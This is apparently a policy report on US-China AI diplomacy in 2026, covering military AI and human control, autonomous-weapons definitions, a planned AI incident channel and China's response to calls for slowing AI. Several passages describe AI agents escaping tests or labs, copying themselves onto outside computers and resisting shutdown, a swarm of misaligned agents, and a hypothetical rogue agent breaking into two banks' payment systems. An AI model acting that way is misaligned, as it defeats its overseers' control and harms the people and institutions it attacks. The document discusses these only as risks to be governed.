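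On AI, the Chinese account includes only Xi's general call for closer communication about the risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", with nothing specifically about the military (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it | Shenzhen, as China described it |
|---|---|---|---|
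| **What it covers** | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions made with AI, especially major actions | AI in general |
| **What it requires** | Human control | A human involved, and no autonomous major action | Closer communication, and AI always under human control |
| **Who is on record** | Both governments | One American official | Xi, in China's own account |
| **Form** | Written readouts | Television interview | Written readout |

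Bessent's statement contains two different rules. A rule that humans must take part in *any* military decision is hard to reconcile with guns that the American and Chinese navies already use. In its automatic mode, the American Phalanx detects an incoming missile and fires without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. Chinese warships carry similar guns. Either these guns break the rule, or switching one on counts as human involvement and the rule forbids very little.

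Later in the interview, Bessent repeated the narrower rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This rule allows automatic defenses, but it would also allow machines to choose every target once a general had approved the operation. The two governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

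Xi's statement is broader, since it applies to civilian chatbots as well as missiles, but it commits China to less. It contains a general principle and a proposal to keep talking, which China's military could accept without changing any of its weapons.

No written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He may have applied a general remark by Xi to military matters, or Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing chose to publish. Bessent's account is consistent with Xi's public remarks, but only a Chinese text or statement could show that Beijing considers itself committed.

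On November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not describe them or say when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The declaration with Russia

Later on November 19, Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. In a joint declaration, they committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security", reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

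"Strategic stability" seems to have its older, nuclear meaning here, rather than the broad one Beijing uses for its whole relationship with Washington. At the start of the meeting, Xi called nuclear arsenals a "sword of Damocles" and mentioned global strategic stability alongside preventing nuclear war and upholding the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation 'hard to do psychologically'*.

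Unlike Bessent's understanding, the declaration has been published by all three governments. Their versions differ mainly in the order of the countries' names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). Little in the declaration's nuclear paragraph is new. The sentence about nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan and a 1985 US-Soviet statement, and China had already endorsed it in January 2022 with the other four permanent members of the Security Council.

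The promised dialogue has no timetable, and the leaders did not announce talks on cutting arsenals. China has always refused to join three-way talks on such cuts. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February, and the Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

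A dialogue on nuclear risk would be a natural place to discuss AI in early warning, which the Lima sentence does not mention. The declaration does not require the three governments to raise it there.

### The weapons China would ban

For more than a decade, governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. The talks take place under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, and decisions require consensus. In 2018 China became the first permanent member of the Security Council to support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it did not propose banning their development.

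China defines these weapons extremely narrowly. In a position paper that year, it listed five basic characteristics that a weapon must have, at a minimum, to meet the definition. The table applies them to an imagined drone that finds and attacks tanks without human approval.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's paper | Does the tank-hunting drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough of a payload to kill. | Yes |
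| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the whole task. | Yes, if nobody intervenes after launch |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started. | No, if it accepts an order to abort |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets. | No, it looks for tanks |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what humans expect. | No, its software is fixed before launch |

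The drone has only two of the five characteristics, so China's ban would not cover it, although many campaigners would call it a killer robot. A weapon with all five would kill indiscriminately, be impossible to stop and change in ways its owner can't predict. No competent army would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Critics therefore say the proposal would ban almost nothing. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, called China's position "strategic ambiguity" in 2018 because it let Beijing support a ban while its armed forces kept developing autonomous weapons.

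A 2022 Chinese paper partly answered the critics. It divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the same five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the laws of war, and humans must always control them and be able to suspend them. These conditions would rule out more weapons than the ban does. But China proposed no common test of whether a weapon meets them, so each government could declare its own weapons acceptable.

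China's position is close to that of other military powers. Russia opposes any new treaty on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. China differs more from the Red Cross and the many smaller states that want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to strictly limit the rest. In December 2023, 152 countries, including the United States, voted in the General Assembly to request a UN report on autonomous weapons, while China abstained.

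### Three summits and a white paper

A separate series of summits deals with the military use of AI more generally. China and the United States both endorsed the final document of the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The document was a "call to action" for governments to use military AI responsibly, and it contained no specific limits.

In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. A reporter who questioned Sullivan in Lima described the document as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Two months after the Seoul meeting, China accepted a narrower sentence on the same subject from Washington. It may have preferred to make such a promise directly to the United States, as an equal, and to have Xi make it.

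At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. Neither China nor the United States did. At the 2024 summit, the United States had endorsed the final document and China had refused.

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's government repeated its position that major powers should be prudent with military AI, keep weapons under human control and not use the technology to seek absolute military superiority. The last principle is aimed at the United States, which openly seeks such superiority. CCTV reminded its viewers that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called for an "AI-first" way of fighting in a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy. The white paper also restated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its demand that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals make cuts first.

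### What the Chinese military is buying

Procurement records show that China's military wants AI in most of its work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes won the most contracts, but many suppliers were younger civilian firms and universities. That makes it hard to separate the military's AI from the commercial AI that the rest of China's rules cover.

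In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models and drives itself on support missions, Reuters reported later that year. Reuters also found Chinese tenders and patents for robot dogs that scout in packs and for drone swarms that track targets. A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones.

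None of this violates the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also doesn't show that China has fielded weapons that kill without human approval, since armies issue tenders for things they don't yet have and may use parades to exaggerate their abilities. But the purchases do conflict with Bessent's account if it means that humans take part in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to decide faster than its enemies. An army gains little speed from AI if an officer has to study each recommendation before acting on it.

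In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found Chinese military writers worried about poor training data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The Party also has reason to be cautious because it insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and a weapon that makes its own decisions would weaken that control. This may be the best reason to believe that Beijing means what it says about human control, at least for the largest decisions.

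### Talking in a military crisis

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their militaries. CBS News reported this from the one-page Chinese readout, which gave few details. Xi had called for regular contact between the armed forces amid tension over Taiwan, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. The memorandum is separate from the channel for AI incidents agreed at the same summit.

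On paper, the two militaries have channels for communicating. Their defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, and rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft have been in place since 2014. The White House readout from Lima lists defense policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and calls between regional commanders, all of which had resumed over the previous year.

Military contacts with the United States had to resume because Beijing had broken them off, canceling several in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has used military contacts to show displeasure, so they have tended to stop when relations were worst. A new memorandum will help only if it changes this pattern,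 for example by obliging both sides to answer a call whatever the state of relations.

Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS similarly said the AI hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

### Limits that nobody can inspect

The main objection to any agreement on military AI is that neither side could check whether the other was complying. Inspectors and satellites can count missiles and bombers, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step in minutes. No army would let inspectors read the code, because they would learn how the weapon picks its targets. Even if one did, it could load different code after they left.

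Both sides also have a reason to cheat. If human approval adds a few seconds and the faster side wins, each will suspect the other of planning to drop approval once fighting starts, and may plan to do the same. In an article for HK01 after the Washington summit, Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the state think tank CICIR, called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody will pause alone for fear of losing the initiative in fields that include military AI.

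Li nevertheless favored an agreement. He proposed warnings of risks, notification of incidents and red lines around the most dangerous behavior, so that the two countries would be less likely to misjudge each other. None of these requires inspecting code. Beijing is also used to making promises that nobody can verify. Since 1964 it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, though many American planners do not rely on that pledge.

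In September 2026 CNN reported that a chatbot used by a US intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. According to CCTV's account of the story, American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped write it.

Humans were involved throughout, so the preparations would have satisfied Bessent's rule even if the boarding had gone ahead. An officer prevented it by checking where the information came from. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The case supports his concern and suggests that a useful rule would cover both an order and the evidence behind it.

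If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, American officers could have used a working crisis line to tell their Chinese counterparts that the boarding was a mistake before Beijing decided how to respond. The Americans would only have needed to be believed for a few hours while they withdrew, without having to prove anything about their software.

Without such a line between the two militaries, declared limits could even make a crisis worse. If both governments insist that humans control every major military action, an attack by a malfunctioning drone will look deliberate. The government that owns the drone would have to admit the malfunction quickly and the other would have to believe it, and neither is likely if their officers have never spoken.

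The objection is therefore strongest for war. Neither side can safely assume that the other will keep humans in charge of conventional weapons once speed decides battles, and nothing agreed in Shenzhen changes that. The objection is weaker for accidents in peacetime, when both governments want to avoid a fight, and for the order to use nuclear weapons, which no leader has much reason to hand to a machine. Liao says governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and should work them out "before paying a terrible price".

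## How the AI talks between Beijing and Washington work

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiate tariffs for the United States and China, also lead the two countries' official talks on AI. Their governments have held two formal exchanges on the subject, in May 2024 and September 2026, and planned another for November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.

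| | Geneva, May 2024 | Beijing, May 2026 | New York and Washington, September 2026 | November 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Diplomats and security officials | Trump and Xi | Bessent and He, then Trump and Xi | Not announced |
| **American topics** | Misuse of AI, including by China | Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | Alerts about incidents that threaten national security | Testing before release, human judgment, alerts |
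| **Chinese topics** | American restrictions on Chinese AI, the role of the UN | No details published | No details published | Grading risks, rules for reporting incidents |
| **Result** | No joint statement | An agreement to hold talks | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None known |

### Geneva, May 2024

The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the CAC, the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The newsletter infers that Washington wanted a specialized channel on AI risks and that Beijing hoped the talks would steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks once had.

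At the talks, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by China", which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to chip controls and other pressure on their AI industry. Afterwards both governments called the talks constructive and said they wanted more, but they announced no joint project.

AI Safety in China says the Geneva talks led to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons six months later. This is doubtful, because the officials in Geneva probably did not discuss nuclear decisions. After Trump returned to office, the two governments' dealings on AI were mainly about chips.

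### From Beijing to Washington

On May 19, 2026, four days after Trump left Beijing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He gave no agenda. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump was less sure. He told Fox News it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails while competing, then said "we want to have some guardrails".

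Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but they took four months to begin. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation and that the talks would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

The exchange took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade framework and the first under Trump, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. Other reports, including Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, described the November round as the first, although both governments called it the "next" exchange in their summit texts.

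Those texts, published after the summit, are almost identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. Each announces a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits".

The governments described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI, with the UN at the center of governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump went further on September 29, saying he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (Zaobao, *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*).

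*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) found that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up". The two conflict less than they seem to, because a warning line does not slow any American developer. Trump could approve one and still tell reporters, as CBS News quoted him, that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". It would be harder for him to reconcile that statement with an agreement that required companies to take certain steps before releasing a model.

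### Why finance officials lead

The formal reason economic officials lead the dialogue on both sides is that it belongs to the trade talks. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent set it up as the heads of their trade delegations, under the existing "economic and trade consultation mechanism", and the Commerce Ministry listed the agreement on AI among the results of that round (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

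Neither side seems to have explained why it preferred this arrangement to the one used in Geneva. Convenience is a likely reason. The September round was the eighth under the mechanism, so He and Bessent already knew each other, had working staffs and could reach their presidents. Bessent had also been dealing with the leading American laboratories, and in May he told CNBC that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been "very good partners" to the government. The American administration rejects global governance of AI, so it may also find a trade deal easier to defend than an agreement negotiated by diplomats.

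Including AI in the trade talks has drawbacks. Negotiators now discuss it alongside tariffs, soybeans and chip controls, and under pressure they may trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, the AI dialogue has no other channel. Trade officials also can't judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is sound. The Chinese delegation in Geneva included the CAC and the industry ministry, which regulate AI companies, but neither government has published a list of who attended the AI session in September.

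### What Beijing said about "super intelligence"

The White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he says, it makes the intelligence sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House fact sheet, Trump and Xi agreed to use the new term.

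China's own announcement does not support this. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" throughout, as does the State Council's text. When reporters asked about the new name on September 26, the Foreign Ministry answered that China values and respects the American wording, and that all sides can discuss it and seek consensus as the technology develops, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. This was a polite refusal to adopt the name, which let Beijing keep its own term without arguing with Trump over a word he cares about.

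Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, and no such system is in public use. The White House uses the term for AI in general. If a later agreement required alerts about "SI incidents", a lawyer could argue that no alert was needed for an incident involving an ordinary coding agent, because the agent was not superintelligent. Defining the term at the start of the agreement would remove the problem.

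### Whether the November round took place

China announced that the next exchange would take place "in November", while the United States announced that it would take place "by November". Officials disclosed few other details. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether senior officials would attend, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred him to "the responsible department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*.

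The Korea Times took the November date to be that of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on November 19, and Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military AI that appears in no written statement. But two later articles described the dialogue as still to come. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on November 21 that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date and had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, described the round on November 24 as due that month.

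Only the Taiwanese newspaper gave the date of November 27, an awkward one for American officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving. By the end of the month, no report had appeared that the meeting took place. Beijing does announce such meetings when it wants to. The Commerce Ministry publicized the farm trade talks of November 23 and 24 the day after they ended, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The lack of a similar notice about AI is a weak sign that the round was delayed, though officials may have met quietly or announced it later. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives both governments a reason to have something ready.

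### Bessent's agenda and the Chinese one

Bessent set out the American agenda in New York on November 10. The two countries would exchange best practices on pre-release testing and human judgment, and alert each other directly to serious incidents. These measures were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak reported that he had earlier mentioned protocols for agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

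The nearest thing to a Chinese agenda came on October 2 from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss on AI in November"). It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would move on to specific questions in November. The account listed three:

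1. **Grading risks.** The two sides would settle what counts as a "major risk" and which model behavior amounts to serious loss of control.
2. **Reporting incidents.** They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report.
3. **Wider participation.** China should take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries should be heard.

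The second item is stricter than anything Bessent has described in public, since it includes consequences for silence. It is hard to tell how seriously to take it, because Yuyuan Tantian often carries messages Beijing wants foreigners to read, but no ministry has to defend what it publishes. Still, the list weakens the idea that China only wants a vague conversation.

Abiri, a legal scholar writing in the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, wants the talks to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's agenda touches on this too, but it involves exchanging best practices, which each company would be free to ignore.

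### Liu Chong's proposal

Liu Chong made the most developed Chinese proposal, shortly after the Washington summit. He heads a center for technology and strategy at CICIR, the think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarized his argument from a South China Morning Post report.

Liu would start with a shared vocabulary that governments, companies and researchers in both countries can all use. They would need common answers to three questions:

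- How much independent action by an AI system is dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behavior count as a security incident?
- As risk grows, when should developers slow training or stop it?

He argues that the two countries should raise or lower their level of response as the risk changes, rather than build the system on fixed red lines. AI is changing too fast, in his view, for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. For the same reason, he would put mutual understanding ahead of a comprehensive set of rules.

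In a hypothetical example, the two governments might compare test results once a quarter at the lowest level, when models can help a hacker but only under a person's direction. If agents began breaking out of tests, the governments would move up a level, report each case and require tighter isolation. If an agent copied itself onto outside computers and resisted shutdown, the highest level would apply and developers would pause training similar models.

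Under Liu's proposal, the two countries would not need the same industrial policies, and they would not share core technology or the trained parameters of their models. They would manage risks separately from the technology race, in what he calls a "space of trust", and would continue even if the race got worse. Liu also calls on governments to supervise the leading AI companies more closely, so that a few firms do not decide how the world governs AI. He says American companies should be the first to disclose risks, because most of the strongest American models are closed to outside inspection. Once safety tools are mature enough for general use, he wants them to become public goods that other countries can use to defend themselves.

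| | Bessent, November 10 | Liu Chong, September |
|---|---|---|
| **Models before release** | Exchange testing methods | Agree on what counts as dangerous |
| **Human control** | Keep human judgment in command | Agree on how much autonomy is too much |
| **Incidents** | Alert each other to serious ones | Agree on which behavior is an incident |
| **Slowing development** | No proposal | Agree on when to slow or stop training |
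| **Companies** | No proposal | Closer supervision, with American firms first to disclose risks |

The proposals in the first three rows are fairly compatible, since Bessent's alerts cannot work until someone has defined a serious incident. Those in the fourth conflict, because a shared rule on when to stop training is the kind of brake Trump has ruled out. It is surprising that a Chinese security think tank proposed such a rule, since Beijing firmly rejected American calls for a slowdown that month, although Liu's version would bind both countries.

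His case against red lines is only partly convincing. A fixed rule can go out of date or forbid something that turns out to be harmless. But each response level needs a trigger, which is itself a line. Two governments that cannot agree on one red line may not find it easier to agree on four or five, and either could avoid a burdensome response by insisting that the risk had not risen. Outsiders can also tell more easily whether a government has broken a plain prohibition.

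Other Chinese experts do want red lines. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS called them the key to any agreement on AI in nuclear command systems, according to AI Safety in China. Li Yan, who works at the same think tank as Liu, also favors them. Liu's proposal is therefore one position in a debate among Chinese experts, not the government's opening position in the talks.

### The incident channel as announced

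The official text on the channel is a single sentence in each country's announcement. Officials and reporters have since added details, some of them inconsistent. Before the summit, Washington proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the agreed text covers AI (or "SI") incidents of any kind. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent spoke in November of "serious" incidents and said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about those involving its own models.

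If a company's chatbot leaked a million customers' data, that might count as an incident under the agreed text, but not under the original American proposal. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

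Washington and Beijing have not said whether their AI channel will be a telephone, an encrypted message system or a list of email addresses. The press often compares it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a teleprinter. That line opened in 1963, and operators in both capitals tested it every hour.

### An attack on two banks

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the payment systems of a large bank in New York and another in Shanghai. It is 1 p.m. on a winter Tuesday in New York and 2 a.m. on Wednesday in Shanghai. The agent runs on rented servers in a third country, and nobody knows who started it or which model it uses.

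| Step | What officials would have to settle | Do public documents settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Detection** | How soon the banks tell their own governments | Yes, in each country's domestic rules |
| **2. Classification** | Whether this is an AI incident, and a serious one | **Not specified** |
| **3. Duty to warn** | Which government must speak first | **Not specified** for an agent of unknown origin |
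| **4. The call** | Who contacts whom, and how | **Not specified** |
| **5. Disclosure** | What each side reveals | **Not specified** |
| **6. Response** | What the other side must do | **Not specified** |
| **7. Follow-up** | Who investigates and keeps a record | **Not specified** |

The banks' own staff would probably notice first, from failed payments or odd logins. American banks have up to 36 hours to notify their federal regulator of a serious computer incident. Chinese rules generally give operators of critical infrastructure one hour. If each bank took the full time allowed, Beijing would know about the attack in Shanghai more than a day before Washington knew about the one in New York.

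Investigators would then have to work out that an AI agent was responsible, since the attack might at first look like the work of an ordinary gang of hackers. The agent's speed, or the way it changed tactics when blocked, might reveal it, but that could take days. Officials who waited for certainty would call too late to help, but calling about every suspicious login would soon get them ignored.

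The unknown origin causes the most trouble at the third step. Bessent described warnings about a country's *own* models, but here neither government knows whether the model is its own, so neither has clearly promised to say anything. Identifying the model might not settle the question, because if criminals in a third country had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and retrained it for theft, Beijing could reasonably deny that it was a Chinese incident and Washington could reasonably disagree.

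If a bank were attacked, the Treasury would be a natural choice to make the call for the American side, because it is responsible for the financial sector's cybersecurity and its secretary leads the dialogue. It is harder to guess who would answer in China, where it would be the middle of the night. It could be He's office, the Commerce Ministry, the CAC or the central bank. If officers on either side suspected a military operation, they might use the separate military crisis line instead, and the two lines could then carry contradictory messages.

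The caller could disclose very little, saying only, "One of our banks is under attack too, and we did not do this." More useful information would include the addresses of the servers, a copy of the malicious code and the flaw that let the agent in. Intelligence services in both countries would resist sharing the flaw, because the other side could use it before every bank had fixed it.

Someone would then have to stop the agent. The company renting out the servers could switch them off, and if the agent reached its model through a paid account, the model's developer could close the account. Neither government could order a company in a third country to act, though a request from both would be hard to refuse. No publicly known rule requires the government that receives an alert to reply, investigate or hold off on retaliating in the meantime.

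The two governments also haven't said what happens afterwards. Yuyuan Tantian argued that a record of cases requires reports, and that nobody can learn how the risks develop without that record. In this example, the evidence would be split evenly between the two investigations.

Even so, the very short message would be useful. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warned that a country under attack by an autonomous system may struggle to tell an accident from an order from its rival, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. If Washington learned within an hour that a bank in Shanghai had been hit in the same way, it would have good reason to doubt that Beijing was behind the attack. That might delay a counterattack until investigators knew more, though it would not be proof, since a government could damage one of its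 own banks as cover. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, Sisson's Chinese counterpart in the same unofficial dialogue, would go further and give finance, energy and healthcare special protection from autonomous attack.

### Would Beijing call, or answer?

Beijing might not use the channel to report a serious incident. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, a report would embarrass the Party, alert a rival to a weakness and perhaps help justify more chip controls. Lower-level officials might not even tell Beijing. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Chinese officials hid cases from the public and from foreign health experts for months. American officials also have reasons to stay silent. Companies would object to sharing details of their models, and Trump told reporters after the summit that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

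The record of military hotlines adds to the doubt about an AI hotline. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia policy, said that when Americans had used the hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In 2023 China's defense minister declined a call about the surveillance balloon. One common explanation is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak to a foreign government in a crisis until the leadership has decided what to say. If so, better equipment would not help, and an AI hotline would have the same problem unless its staff had standing permission to answer.

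*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) bases its case for an incident line on regular contact. Steve Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, and his colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. They see silence in past crises as a reason to practice rather than give up. Officials who exchange a test message every week know who is at the other end and quickly notice if nobody is there.

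The link with trade may help protect the AI talks. Beijing has often cut military contacts to show displeasure because it loses little by doing so, but cutting off Bessent would put tariff reductions at risk. Military contacts never had this protection, though it lasts only as long as both sides want a trade deal.

Reporting is most in doubt for accidents that a government can hide. If an agent escaped inside a Chinese company's network and did no damage abroad, Washington would probably hear nothing, whatever the channel's rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to have had this problem in mind at the UN Security Council in September. Roytburg reported that Amodei wanted governments to build ways of verifying each other's commitments first and a global alert system after that, but Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts.

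The doubt is weaker for an attack like the one on the two banks. Each government would know the other could see part of what had happened, and silence would look like guilt. Beijing could send a short denial and a warning without admitting fault. A rule could require each side to acknowledge a message within an hour, even if only to say that it was looking into the matter. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and both would quickly learn whether anyone was answering.

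## What Beijing refuses to give in return for AI safety talks

China has agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States and to set up an incident channel. Various Americans want more from China, but it has resisted on four points.

| Dispute | What they want | Who wants it | Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing down** | Slower progress in the most capable AI, with the United States still ahead | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but not Trump | Portraying China as a threat disrupts global AI governance. |
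| **Chips** | The most advanced chips kept from Chinese companies, whether they buy or rent them | The White House, many in Congress, Anthropic | Washington stretches "national security" to protect a monopoly on computing power. |
| **Distillation** | An end to Chinese companies training on American models without permission | The White House, US security agencies, American laboratories | Distillation is normal, American companies do it too, and China will retaliate if punished for it. |
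| **Open-weight models** | Limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to download | Some critics of Beijing, but not the White House | Open models help companies everywhere and do not make the world less safe. |

### Slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been speeding up its own progress since about the summer by helping to build the next generation of models. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown Amodei what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet.

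He did not propose a halt. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
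3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argued that the United States could slow AI development only by as much as it led China, according to OhmyNews. He therefore wanted to widen that lead by banning sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by acting against chip smuggling, remote use of foreign data centers, distillation and the theft of models. He wrote that these measures, if done well, would greatly increase the lead within three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*.

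According to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, *Global Times* described Amodei's three steps as choking China's development first and then offering conditional talks on a slowdown. That description is hostile but partly fair. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen in order, so he was not insisting that China wait, but he did want the lead over China to grow while the two sides talked.

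Even an equal slowdown would favor whoever is ahead. Suppose American laboratories lead by a year and both countries cut their speed in half. China would then need two years, not one, to reach the point where the Americans are now. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington would have to use threats to get a mutual deal.

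Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied to Amodei on September 14. He was probably objecting to the description of China as a threat rather than dismissing AI's dangers. The reporter had asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. English-language reports said Guo condemned "fearmongering", but his Chinese words, as Lianhe Zaobao quoted them, were closer to "spreading threat narratives". This reading is also consistent with Xi's own warnings about loss of control. Forbes BiH noted that Guo did not comment directly on slowing down.

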